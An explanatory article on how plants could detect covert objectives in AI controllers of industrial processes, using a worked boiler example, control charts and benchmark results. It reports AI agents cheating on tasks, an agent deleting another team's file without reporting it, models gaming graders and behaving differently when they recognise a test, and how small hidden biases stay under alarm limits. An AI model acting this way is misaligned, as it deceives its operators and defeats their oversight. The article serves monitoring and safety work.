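# Detecting Covert Objectives in AI Systems That Control Industrial Processes

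## How an AI runs a plant, and what an unstated objective would look like

Industrial process control keeps processes such as distillation, steam generation and gas treatment at the conditions their operators want. Automatic controllers have done most of this for decades, while people in a control room watch the readings and step in when something drifts. Since 2022, a few plants have handed some of the work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which set valves and fuel flows using rules learned in training rather than written by engineers.

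Most plants can meet their targets in more than one way, so an AI controller could keep every pressure, level and purity on the operators' screens at its target and still steer the plant towards a goal nobody asked for. Such a goal is a covert objective. How an operator might find one depends on what the controller reads, what it adjusts and where its objective is encoded. These differ considerably between a valve controller and an AI agent that reads and writes text.

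### The control loop

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a mixture by boiling point. A sensor measures the liquid level in the column and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a new valve position. An actuator, usually a motor or an air-driven diaphragm, then moves the valve. This changes how much liquid leaves the column, which changes the level. The sensor measures the new level and the cycle repeats, often every second or so. Engineers call this a closed loop when no person approves each move.

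The level here is a controlled variable, which the controller must hold at a target. The valve opening is a manipulated variable, which the controller adjusts to do this. A large plant has hundreds or thousands of these control loops. A distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers with shared operator screens, runs them together and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Readings within the limits are considered nominal. If a reading reaches a more dangerous value, automatic trips called interlocks shut equipment down regardless of what the controller is doing.

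A controller with five valves and three targets has, roughly speaking, two degrees of freedom, meaning choices left over once it has met the targets. Evonik, a German chemicals company, says that in its own plants there are often "numerous ways to operate the plant properly". Tolerances add more freedom, since a controller that may let a level vary by a few per cent either side of its target has some choice over where in that range to hold it. Engineers normally use this freedom to save energy or reduce wear on equipment, but a controller with a covert objective would use it to pursue that objective instead.

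### Where the objective sits

The commonest industrial controller is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It takes the error e, the setpoint minus the measurement, and sets the valve to

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The three constants determine how strongly the controller responds to each. The objective is a single number, the setpoint, which anyone at the operator screen can read. The formula has no place for a steam price or a preference for one boiler over another.

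Model predictive control, the main form of what plants call advanced process control (APC), handles many variables at once. The controller contains a mathematical model of the process. At each step it predicts the next stretch of operation, searches for the series of moves with the lowest total cost, makes the first move and then starts again with fresh measurements. A simple version of the cost is

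J = Σ [ q(y − r)² + p(Δu)² + c·u ]

where y is the predicted controlled variable, r its target, Δu the size of each valve move and u the valve position. The weight q penalises missing the target, p penalises abrupt moves, and c charges for whatever the valve lets through, such as steam. Here the objective is explicit, and an engineer can open the configuration and read it. Reading it well is harder. A real controller may have dozens of weights, and a small c on one valve, left over from some forgotten problem, will bias the plant for years without looking odd in a list.

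Reinforcement learning ties the running controller to its objective less directly. Engineers write a reward function, a formula that scores each moment of operation. A learning algorithm then tries out actions, usually on a simulator, and adjusts towards those that bring the highest total score. This produces a policy, a function from sensor readings to valve moves, which the plant can run without the reward function. Reading the reward function therefore shows what training pushed towards, but the policy may have learned something different. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which helped develop the best-known industrial algorithm of this type, stressed the importance of the formula in a statement that Yokogawa (2023) published: "The key to reinforcement learning is how the reward function is designed."

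A language-model agent is an AI system built on a model of text. It reads alarms, logs and procedures, writes messages, and issues commands through software. Its operators state the objective in words. An instruction such as "Keep the unit stable and use less steam" doesn't specify how much stability to give up to save steam, so the agent decides based on its training, most of which had nothing to do with the plant. No single file contains the agent's whole effective objective, because it depends on the written instructions, the dispositions its developer trained into it, and whatever it reads on the job.

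### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

According to Yokogawa, the control-system maker that supplied the AI, the first reinforcement-learning system that a plant formally adopted for direct control runs a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, and purifies butadiene, one of the company's raw materials. All public information about the project comes from these two companies, either directly or through outlets reporting what they said. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the fullest description, is a Yokogawa-sponsored article reporting a talk that ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura gave at Yokogawa's user conference in 2026.

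The column had been hard to automate. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances around it, so the liquid level and the heat supply both need tight control, and changes in the weather kept upsetting them. Conventional PID and APC systems could not balance the two, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, ENEOS defined success as continuously making on-specification product, mainly with recovered waste energy, and required at least 30 days of running entirely under the AI's control. By industrial standards, this is a fairly clear stated objective.

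Work began in August 2020. The team built a dynamic simulator from plant data and used it to train an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Engineers then examined the algorithm's control actions and sent it back for more training where its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, the AI only recommended settings, and operators reviewed each one and typed those they accepted into the DCS. The team then gave the AI direct control of the column, which it ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Rule-based limits bounded its moves, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off and return to ordinary control.

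ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, and by 2026 Sakura reported more than four years of use, which must include the year of field testing. During that test year, the system handled outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control.

This is a careful deployment, probably more careful than many that will follow it. Its precautions are well suited to their purpose, guarding against bad moves by the AI, but less suited to catching a covert objective. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would review about 17,000 settings in six months. They can judge whether each setting is reasonable, but a preference that nudged every setting slightly in the same direction would leave each one looking reasonable. Requiring explicable behaviour is a better filter, though an explanation such as "it saves steam" can be true and still leave out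 part of what produced the move.

The 40% figure has a similar gap because it compares the AI with the operators it replaced, not with the best the column could do. A controller that gave up two percentage points of possible savings to pursue another objective would have appeared nearly as successful.

Operators also lost surprise as an informal check. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that during the 35 days several operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it. One says the system sometimes performs operations "that humans would never think of", and sees this as a source of new know-how. That may be right, but a crew that has learned to expect strange moves will not treat one as a warning. The staff also say the level stays within 5% of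 its target either way, and they hope to tighten that to about 2%, which would leave less room for an unstated objective.

The two companies' accounts disagree on whether the AI control model changed after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. According to Yokogawa's case page, a new version of the model, "with even higher stability", started up in April 2022 after the shutdown. Both may be true in some sense. But an investigator comparing the controller's current and past behaviour needs to know exactly which model ran on which date, because records from an earlier model describe a different controller.

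### Newer deployments

Yokogawa has since moved from one column to a larger process. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Acid gas removal strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas, typically by washing the gas with an amine solution and then boiling the solution clean with steam. The engineers again trained the agents on a simulator, and introduced them in three phases. Initial results show 10% to 15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power and far fewer interventions by operators. These are the vendor's own early figures, published while the detailed evaluation was still running. In November 2026 the company released a version of its standard control system, CENTUM, that supports AI control (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026).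 A plant that already uses CENTUM could then switch on AI control as a feature, without making it a research project as ENEOS had.

Honeywell, a rival supplier, aims to automate the operator's work more than the control of individual valves. Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions, with a proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The trial took place in a live production environment, according to Indian Chemical News (2026). In Hydrocarbon Processing's version of the announcement, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations, and Honeywell presents this as a way for less experienced staff to run plants. The term "AI agents" does not establish whether language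 models are involved. The staffing argument matters either way, because an inexperienced operator is less likely to notice that a plant is running oddly.

Many industrial AI systems advise operators rather than control the plant. Evonik's COMPAS, which learned from more than a million simulated operating scenarios, recommends efficient settings at plants in Marl and Antwerp, and a human operator makes the final decision. It has cut specific steam consumption there by about 6%. Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant on industrial cyber risk, argues that this difference in authority matters more than any difference in ability. In Koelemij (2026), *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, he places AI systems on a spectrum from planning advice to direct changes of setpoints. The closer a system is to direct control, the shorter the path from a digital decision to a physical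 consequence. He adds that advice also shapes action. The Yokkaichi review period supports this point, since operators there applied the AI's settings themselves for six months.

### Two boilers and a covert objective

A covert objective is a goal that shapes the controller's actions but that its operators did not state and its reported outputs do not show. This definition excludes faults such as a sticking valve or a drifting sensor, which change the plant's behaviour without serving a goal. It also excludes a safety margin that operators asked for, because they stated that goal. A controller that wastes fuel and displays the waste on the main screen may have a bad objective, but hardly a covert one. The definition does not require intent, and most of the ways a covert objective could arise involve none.

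A small invented plant makes this concrete. Two identical boilers, A and B, feed steam into a header, the shared pipe from which a factory draws its supply. The factory needs 100 tonnes an hour (t/h). A boiler that makes s t/h of steam burns

f(s) = 0.070s + 0.0001s²

t/h of fuel. The operators' stated objective is to hold the header pressure at its target and burn as little fuel as possible.

Header pressure rises when the boilers together make more steam than the factory draws, and falls when they make less. How the load is split between them doesn't affect the pressure. The controller adjusts two fuel flows, to A and B, to meet one pressure target, so it has one degree of freedom left, which is how to divide the load.

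Equal shares are best. To see why, write the loads as 50 + d and 50 − d. The linear terms of the fuel formula add up to the same amount whatever d is, and the squared terms leave a total of

7.50 + 0.0002d²

t/h. Any departure from an even split costs fuel, but a small departure costs very little, because the cost grows with the square of d.

| Load on A (t/h) | Load on B (t/h) | Fuel, A (t/h) | Fuel, B (t/h) | Total fuel (t/h) | Header pressure |
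|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.50 | on target |
| 60 | 40 | 4.56 | 2.96 | 7.52 | on target |
| 70 | 30 | 5.39 | 2.19 | 7.58 | on target |

Suppose the controller covertly spares boiler B by running the plant at 60/40. Boiler B carries a fifth less load than it should and boiler A a fifth more, so A will presumably wear out sooner. The factory still gets its 100 t/h, and the pressure trace doesn't change. Fuel use rises by 0.02 t/h, or 0.27%. Over a year of continuous running, that adds about 175 tonnes on annual use of some 65,700. A monitoring chart could take a long time to signal such a small change in total fuel.

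A very weak hidden preference can produce such a split. Suppose the controller minimises fuel plus a penalty of 0.004 for every tonne of steam from boiler B. The total is then 7.50 + 0.0002d² + 0.004(50 − d), which is lowest where 0.0004d = 0.004, at d = 10. At an even split, an extra tonne of steam from either boiler takes 0.080 tonnes of fuel, so a penalty of 5% of that on one boiler is enough to shift a fifth of its load. The effect is large because the fuel curve is so flat that uneven splits use little extra fuel.

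An operator who opens the right screen will see the 60/40 split, but can't tell from that alone whether the AI has a covert objective, because a fouled burner on boiler B would justify the same split.

### How such a goal could get there

The surcharge might be in the reward function. For example, an engineer might have added a small penalty on boiler B's load while a leaking tube awaited repair. No one removed the penalty after the repair, and the controller was trained with it. The current operators, who arrived later, believe that the controller minimises fuel. The controller is doing what its reward function specifies, so the fault is in the specification. An auditor who reads the reward function line by line has a fair chance of finding it.

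An unstated objective can also arise when the reward function contains nothing extra. Suppose it covers only fuel and pressure, but in the training simulator boiler B happened to trip whenever its load went much above 40. The policy that scored best in training would keep B's load low, and would continue to do so in a plant where B never trips. Machine-learning researchers know this pattern from much simpler settings. Axel Højmark, Jérémy Scheurer and their co-authors recall the standard example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right, presumably because both behaviors earned the same reward in training. The fuel bill is the same whether the boiler controller has a wrong goal or a wrong belief about boiler B, and the distinction means little for a policy that maps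 readings straight to valve moves.

A person could also introduce the unstated objective. A contractor with a performance guarantee on boiler B, or an intruder who wants to cause harm, could alter the reward, the simulator, the training data or the finished policy. Koelemij describes a compromised system that still looks normal while it makes small changes, each plausible by itself, that together bring the plant closer to hazardous conditions. For him, the danger is that the system keeps working, but towards an objective that someone has corrupted.

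For detection, the practical difference between these routes is whether something has tailored the effect to escape the monitoring. A forgotten penalty or a simulator quirk escapes notice only by luck, because the size of its effect is unrelated to the alarm limits. A saboteur can look up the limits and stay under them. Training can produce a similar result without a saboteur. If the reward function also penalises alarms, as a sensible engineer might well arrange, training will favour ways of sparing boiler B that set off no alarm.

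### Unstated goals in AI agents

There is now plenty of evidence that AI systems act on goals their users did not state, though it comes from software tasks, not plants. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's recent models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

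One incident Faisal recounts could almost have happened in a boiler house. An agent had to free space in a storage area that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This freed space as requested, but harmed a team whose work nobody had asked the agent to consider.

For a plant owner, the spread between models is the most useful part of these figures because it makes the choice of model a safety decision. The figures are weaker evidence about hidden goals, since an agent that cheats in one run in twelve may simply be taking the easiest path its instructions left open, with no lasting aim. Instructions do seem to matter. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work that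 passed the visible tests would be accepted, before they had any teammate's example to copy. A plant that judges its controller by a few displayed targets creates much the same situation.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer to measuring a goal. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. In ordinary use the two produce the same behaviour, as the stated and covert objectives do in a boiler house whose only gauge is on the header. So the researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies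 a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to what the grader rewarded grew during training, although nobody had set out to train it.

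These are research versions of an older model, and the finished product went through further training. The result still matters for industrial use because it took an experiment on the model's beliefs to reveal a goal of some strength that would never have appeared in ordinary performance figures. The researchers also found that models recognised some set-ups as tests and adjusted their answers accordingly, which is a problem for anyone who plans to examine a controller by testing it.

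How much of this carries over depends on the controller. The Yokkaichi system only turns readings from one column into positions for two valves, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it has any representation of a grader, an operator or an inspection. It writes no reports, so it cannot use them to mislead anyone. If it has a covert objective, it would be a bias in how readings map to valve moves, which resembles the agent that ran past the coin more than it resembles o3. A language-model agent in a control room would read shift logs, maintenance plans and perhaps the description of its own monitoring, and it would write the explanations that operators use to judge it. Either controller could run the boilers at 60/40, but only the language-model agent could also write in the log that it suspected a burner fault on boiler B.

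### Reported cases in plants

The published accounts of the Yokkaichi and Fadhili controllers mention no covert objective, but they also describe no test designed to find one. Sakura reports four years without model-related problems. The evidence for this is stable levels, good product and lower steam use, and the boiler controller at 60/40 would also do well on comparable measures. Koelemij's compromised optimiser is hypothetical, and he names no plant where it happened.

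None of these deployments provides a documented case of an unstated objective, but that is only weak evidence about how common such cases are. There are few accounts, the people who wrote them had a product to sell or were proud of their project, and a company that found its controller favouring one boiler would have little reason to publicise it.

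## Control charts, and how feedback hides a change

A plant that wants to monitor its controller probably already has control charts. A control chart plots a measurement, or a number calculated from several measurements, against limits that separate ordinary variation from something unusual. The limits come from a baseline, a period of past operation that engineers accept as normal. Plants use these charts to catch failing equipment and drifting product quality, but the method doesn't depend on why the process changed. A chart could detect a controller that has started to favour boiler A just as it detects a leaking valve, but only if the change shows up in the plotted number, and automatic control often prevents that.

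### Charts for one variable

The simplest chart, named after the statistician Walter Shewhart, plots each reading and signals when one falls more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean. If ordinary scatter follows a bell curve, 0.27% of a healthy process's readings fall outside these limits. That means one false alarm every 370 readings on average, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software vendor SigmaXL. The 370 is the chart's in-control average run length. Its out-of-control average run length is the average number of readings it takes to signal after a real change.

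Operators want a long time between false alarms and a short time to detect a real change, but widening the control limits lengthens both. False alarms add up quickly in a large plant. With 52 signals, each read every three minutes and plotted on its own Shewhart chart, a false alarm would sound about every 21 minutes.

Because a Shewhart chart tests each reading separately, it is also poor at detecting small, lasting shifts. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), shows a run of 20 points in which the mean rises by 0.2 standard deviations halfway through, but no point crosses the limits.

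The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead. For an upward shift it keeps a running total

C(i) = max[0, C(i−1) + x(i) − (μ + k)]

where x(i) is the latest reading, μ the baseline mean and k a small allowance called the slack. A matching total tracks downward shifts. The chart signals when either total passes a threshold H. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they hope to catch, then choose H to give a tolerable rate of false alarms.

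For the combined fuel use of the two boilers, μ is 7.50 and the slack k is 0.01 tonnes an hour (t/h). A reading of 7.56 raises the running total from zero to 0.05, and a reading of 7.47 then lowers it to 0.01. In a healthy process the running total keeps falling back to zero, because the slack is subtracted at every reading. If fuel use rises by more than the slack and stays there, the running total climbs on average, even if each reading adds very little.

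### Charts for many variables at once

Separate charts also miss changes in how variables relate to one another. Hotelling's T² combines many readings into one number:

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of current readings, m is the list of their baseline means, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together. For a single variable, T² is the square of the reading's distance from its mean, measured in standard deviations. For several variables, T² gives more weight to combinations of readings that were rare in the baseline.

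With dozens of closely related sensors, the matrix S becomes hard to invert reliably. Engineers therefore often start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns of joint movement that account for most of the baseline's variation. They then plot two statistics. T² now measures how far the plant has moved along those patterns. The squared prediction error (SPE, also written Q) is the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and the closest readings the patterns can reproduce.

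The boiler example shows why a plant needs both T² and the SPE. Suppose that during the baseline the factory's demand ranged from 80 to 120 t/h of steam and the boilers always shared it equally. The two fuel flows rose and fell together, and PCA would treat this as the main pattern. At a demand of 120 t/h, each boiler burns 4.56 t/h. T² is fairly high because demand is at the edge of its range, and the SPE stays near zero. At a demand of 100 t/h and a 60/40 split, boiler A again burns 4.56 t/h, but boiler B burns only 2.96 t/h. Total fuel is almost the same as with an equal split, so T² barely moves, but the SPE jumps because the two flows no longer match.

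The two statistics can also respond at different times. *OperAItor* (2026) reports tests on a simulated column in which a pressure sensor began to read wrongly at 15 minutes. The SPE responded first, because the false reading no longer agreed with the others. The larger T² response came at about 47 minutes, after the controller had been acting on the false reading.

### How feedback moves the evidence

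A controller holds the temperature of a heat-producing reactor steady by adjusting a flow of cooling water. If the water arrives a few degrees warmer, the reactor temperature starts to rise, the controller opens the cooling valve further, and the temperature returns to its setpoint. The temperature chart soon looks as it did before, and the only lasting trace is that the valve sits further open. The controller has moved the evidence of the change from the controlled variable, temperature, to the manipulated variable, valve position. Better control leaves less evidence in the controlled variable, which is the one operators watch.

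A controller pursuing a covert objective first changes the manipulated variables. When it shifts load from boiler B to boiler A, the shift does not disturb the header pressure.

Charting the manipulated variables can still miss a lasting offset, because a working controller moves these variables all the time. Sun and Qin (2018), in *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control*, simulated a process with one input and one output and gave the input an offset of 2.05 units, just outside its alarm limit of 2. While the controller ran, nearly half the samples fell inside the limit, because the controller's corrections kept moving the input back within it. With the controller gain set to zero, the input stayed at its offset and every sample fell outside the limit.

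Feedback can hide a loss of safety margin in the same way. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes controllers that hold their target while the stability of the whole system gradually declines, so the problem goes unnoticed until control is about to fail.

### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Most public evidence on how well charts work under feedback comes from one simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Downs and Vogel published it in 1993, and researchers have tested fault detectors on it ever since. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper, and makes two liquid products from four gases. A detector usually receives 52 signals (41 measurements and 11 manipulated variables) every three minutes. In the standard test, the plant runs normally for 8 hours, then one of about 20 faults begins and the run continues for another 40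 hours.

Rato and Reis (2013), in *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process*, compared several charts fairly by adjusting each one's limits until it flagged 1% of samples in a healthy run. Ordinary PCA charts did very well on some faults, flagging about 99% of the faulty samples when the plant lost one of its feeds.

Fault 5, a step change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, shows how feedback can hide a change. The PCA charts signalled at first, then fell back inside their limits as the controllers compensated. They flagged only about a quarter of the samples overall, although the fault persisted throughout. Rato and Reis warn that an operator could wrongly conclude that the plant had returned to normal. Their own charts, which predict the next values from recent ones and monitor the prediction errors, flagged 99.9% of the samples. This method also addresses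 a problem with the ordinary charts, which assume that successive samples are independent. That is rarely true of vessels that take time to fill, empty or change temperature.

Nearly every method failed to reliably detect three of the faults. Fault 3 is a step change in the temperature of feed D, fault 9 is a random variation in the same temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking valve on the condenser's cooling water. The PCA charts flagged between 0.6% and 3.6% of samples during these faults, hardly more than they would flag in a healthy plant. Rato and Reis's charts flagged 38.5% on fault 15 but did no better than the others on faults 3 and 9. Many researchers therefore left the three faults out of their comparisons.

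Luna Villagómez and Mahalec (2024), in *Fault Detection and Identification Using a Novel Process Decomposition Algorithm*, make a reasonable case against trying to detect some faults at all. They use a classification that sorts faults by how far the control system can correct them. The control system can absorb a controllable fault while every measured and manipulated variable stays in its normal range. After a back-to-control fault, such as fault 5, the measured variables recover but at least one manipulated variable ends up outside its usual range. After an uncontrollable fault, some variables never recover. Luna Villagómez and Mahalec treat faults 3, 9 and 15 as controllable and argue that a high detection rate on such faults can be a drawback, because operators who inspected the plant after an alarm would probably find nothing wrong. They consider it an advantage of their method that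 its detection rate on faults 3 and 9 stays close to its false-alarm rate.

This is sensible for maintenance. But a controller with a covert objective that keeps every signal in its normal range produces the same kind of change, so monitoring tuned to ignore controllable faults will ignore that too. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) makes a similar choice with a different method, a statistical test of whether the process still responds to its inputs as it used to. For fault 4, warmer cooling water at the reactor, the controller opened the cooling valve to a new steady position and the test returned p = 1.0000, no sign of change. The paper counts this as an avoided false alarm because the physical process was the same as before, but the process would also be the same if a controller had moved the valve to serve a covert objective.

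### Finding the three hidden faults

Bin Shams, Budman and Duever (2010), in *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques*, found all three faults by working out which variables would show them after the controllers had responded. In fault 3, a change in the feed's temperature disturbs the reactor, which gives off a lot of heat. The controller keeps the reactor temperature at its setpoint, so they reasoned that the average flow of cooling water must change, and they put a CUSUM on that flow. Faults 9 and 15 make a variable swing more widely without moving its mean, so for these they used a version of the CUSUM that accumulates changes in variability.

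| Fault | PCA charts: samples flagged (T² / SPE) | Variable chosen for the CUSUM | Average delay, own CUSUM | Average delay, combined chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6% / 0.6% | Reactor cooling-water flow | 127 hours | 102 hours |
| 9 | 3.4% / 1.0% | Reactor cooling-water outlet temperature | 8 hours | 276 hours |
| 15 | 3.5% / 0.7% | Condenser cooling-water flow | 41 hours | 90 hours |

The detection rates are those of Rato and Reis, and the delays those of Bin Shams and colleagues.

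These faults are described in the literature as undetectable, probably in part because they take longer to detect than the standard test allows. The test ends 40 hours after the fault begins. On average, the CUSUM for fault 3 needs three times as long to signal, and the one for fault 15 signals about an hour after the test ends.

Choosing the right variable mattered as much as adding up the evidence. Bin Shams and colleagues also tried a multivariate CUSUM on all the measurements together, and it detected none of the three faults. The last column of the table shows a milder version of the same problem, which arose when they combined the three CUSUMs into one T² statistic to give operators a single chart. This shortened the delay for fault 3 somewhat but lengthened it for fault 9 from 8 hours to more than 11 days.

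That is a difficulty for anyone looking for a covert objective. The researchers knew which fault they had put into the simulator and could reason forward to the variable it would disturb. An auditor who suspects an unstated goal, but doesn't know what it is, can't tell which variable to pick. The control scheme also helped the researchers, because the conventional controllers in their version of the plant each tie particular measurements to particular valves, which makes a disturbance fairly easy to trace. The AI at Yokkaichi moves only two valves, so charting everything it does would be easy. A learned policy that moved thirty valves together would offer no fixed pairs of measurements and valves to reason from, and it could spread an effect thinly across all thirty.

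Bin Shams and colleagues also detected fault 15 sooner by raising the gain of the loop that controls the condenser's cooling water. The higher gain made the cooling-water flow more variable, which would wear out the valve faster, so a plant would have to decide how much wear to accept for earlier warning. This adjustment is harder to make with a learned controller, which may have no single gain to raise.

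### Later attempts on the same faults

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether modern methods can detect these faults without training on examples of them. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network only on fault-free data to reconstruct sensor readings, and treated large errors as signs of a fault. They measured the chance that a faulty stretch of data gets a higher error than a healthy one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network scored 0.500 on fault 3, 0.537 on fault 9 and 0.519 on fault 15, compared with more than 0.9 on several others.

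The network also scored only 0.515 on fault 4, which the SPE chart of Rato and Reis flagged 98% of the time. One likely reason is that the method subtracts the average from each window of data before analysing it. This removes any steady change in valve position, which is often the only sign of a well-controlled disturbance. The same step would probably remove a lasting bias in an AI controller's valve positions.

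Other results are more encouraging. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports better detection than rival methods on a group of hard faults including 9 and 15, but not 3. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) made the task harder by running ten copies of the plant and putting a weak fault into only one. PCA monitoring detected none of faults 3, 4 and 9. At the larger of the fault sizes tried, a method that allows for curved relations among the variables did best of those tested on faults 3 and 4.

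In *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2025) caught faults 3 and 9 with charts that give each variable an adjustable weight. Setting the weights required examples of faulty operation, which they call the method's main limitation. When they tuned the charts only on faults 1 and 3, the charts also caught faults 2 and 9, though fault 9 less convincingly. This is some evidence that such charts can generalise to other faults, although faults 3 and 9 both disturb the temperature of the same feed.

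Nobody has a library of covert objectives to tune charts on, but a plant could make one. Developers trained the Yokkaichi and Fadhili controllers on simulators. Engineers could use the same simulators to run controllers with hidden preferences added on purpose, such as sparing one boiler or holding a level slightly high, and tune charts to distinguish them from a controller without such preferences. It is unclear how well this would work for a preference nobody thought to add, and faults 3 and 9 are too similar for the move from one to the other to settle the question.

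### How long the boilers would take

At a 60/40 split, the pressure chart shows no change, but total fuel use rises by 0.02 t/h. If hourly fuel use has a standard deviation of 0.075 t/h, or 1% of the total, that rise is 0.27 standard deviations, slightly larger than the shift in Bourazas's lecture example.

An engineer could compare the average of a block of recent hours with the baseline. To hold the risk of a false alarm to 0.1% and have a 90% chance of noticing the change, the number of independent hourly readings needed is

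n = [(3.09 + 1.28) / 0.267]² ≈ 270

or about 11 days. A bell curve exceeds 3.09 standard deviations 0.1% of the time and 1.28 standard deviations 10% of the time.

A smaller imbalance takes much longer to confirm. Extra fuel grows with the square of the imbalance, and the number of readings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the extra fuel, so halving the imbalance multiplies the time by 16. A 70/30 split would take about 17 hours to confirm, and a 55/45 split about six months.

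Most plant operators would rather run a chart continuously than test one block of data. The next table gives average detection delays for two charts of total fuel, each with limits set to allow one false alarm a year. The CUSUM has a slack of 0.01 t/h and a threshold of 1.53 t/h, and its delays come from a standard approximation.

| Split | Extra fuel (t/h) | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
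| 55/45 | 0.005 | 280 days | 65 days |
| 60/40 | 0.020 | 130 days | 5.6 days |
| 70/30 | 0.080 | 9 days | 23 hours |

The choice of chart matters a great deal for small shifts, and a CUSUM takes almost no resources to run. But these figures are best cases, because they assume that the factory's demand stays at 100 t/h, that the fuel meter doesn't drift by even a fraction of a per cent, and that each hour's scatter is independent of the previous hour's. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.5 and halves with each additional hour of separation, the 11 days become about 34.

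A chart of the difference between the two fuel flows would signal far sooner. The difference goes from zero to 1.60 t/h, 80 times the change in the total. If the two meters' errors are independent, the difference is no noisier than the total, and the chart would signal within the first hour. A chart of the SPE of the two flows would do the same. All of these charts need a baseline from before the preference began, because if the controller had run at 60/40 from the start, that split would look normal.

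The fast chart, which tracks the difference in fuel flows, shows only that the split changed, and a fouled burner could justify that. The slow chart tracks extra fuel use, which shows that the plant is doing worse on its stated objective and is much harder to explain as good control. A plant could treat a signal on the fast chart as a reason to start examining the slow one closely.

### Scoring the controller

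Engineers also score controllers directly, and a plant manager might reasonably take a high score as reassurance. The best-known score, the Harris index, compares the variation in a controlled variable with the least that any controller could achieve. Harris and Seppala (2002), in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, give one common form as

η = 1 − σ²mv / σ²y

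where σ²y is the actual variance of the controlled variable and σ²mv the variance under the best possible control. A score of 0 is ideal and a score near 1 is poor.

The lower bound exists because every process has a delay. Suppose a change in fuel takes two sampling periods to affect the header pressure. A disturbance of size 1 adds 1 to the pressure error in the first period and 0.6 in the second, and no feedback controller can act in time to prevent either error. The present controller leaves errors of 0.3 and 0.1 in the next two periods, then none. The unavoidable variance is 1² + 0.6² = 1.36 and the actual variance is 1.46, both as multiples of the disturbance's variance. The index is 1 − 1.36/1.46, or about 0.07, which is very good.

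The index is appealing in large part because it needs no experiment. The errors within the delay are the same under any feedback controller, so engineers who know the delay can estimate them by fitting a time-series model to ordinary operating records.

But the formula contains only the controlled variable, here the header pressure, so the index is 0.07 whether the split is 50/50, 60/40 or 70/30. A controller can regulate that variable as well as the delay allows and still set the remaining degrees of freedom arbitrarily. The basic index also misses a steady offset within a tolerance, such as a column level that always sits 3% above its target, because a constant offset adds no variance. Harris and Seppala recommend replacing the variance with the mean squared error from the target, which includes the offset.

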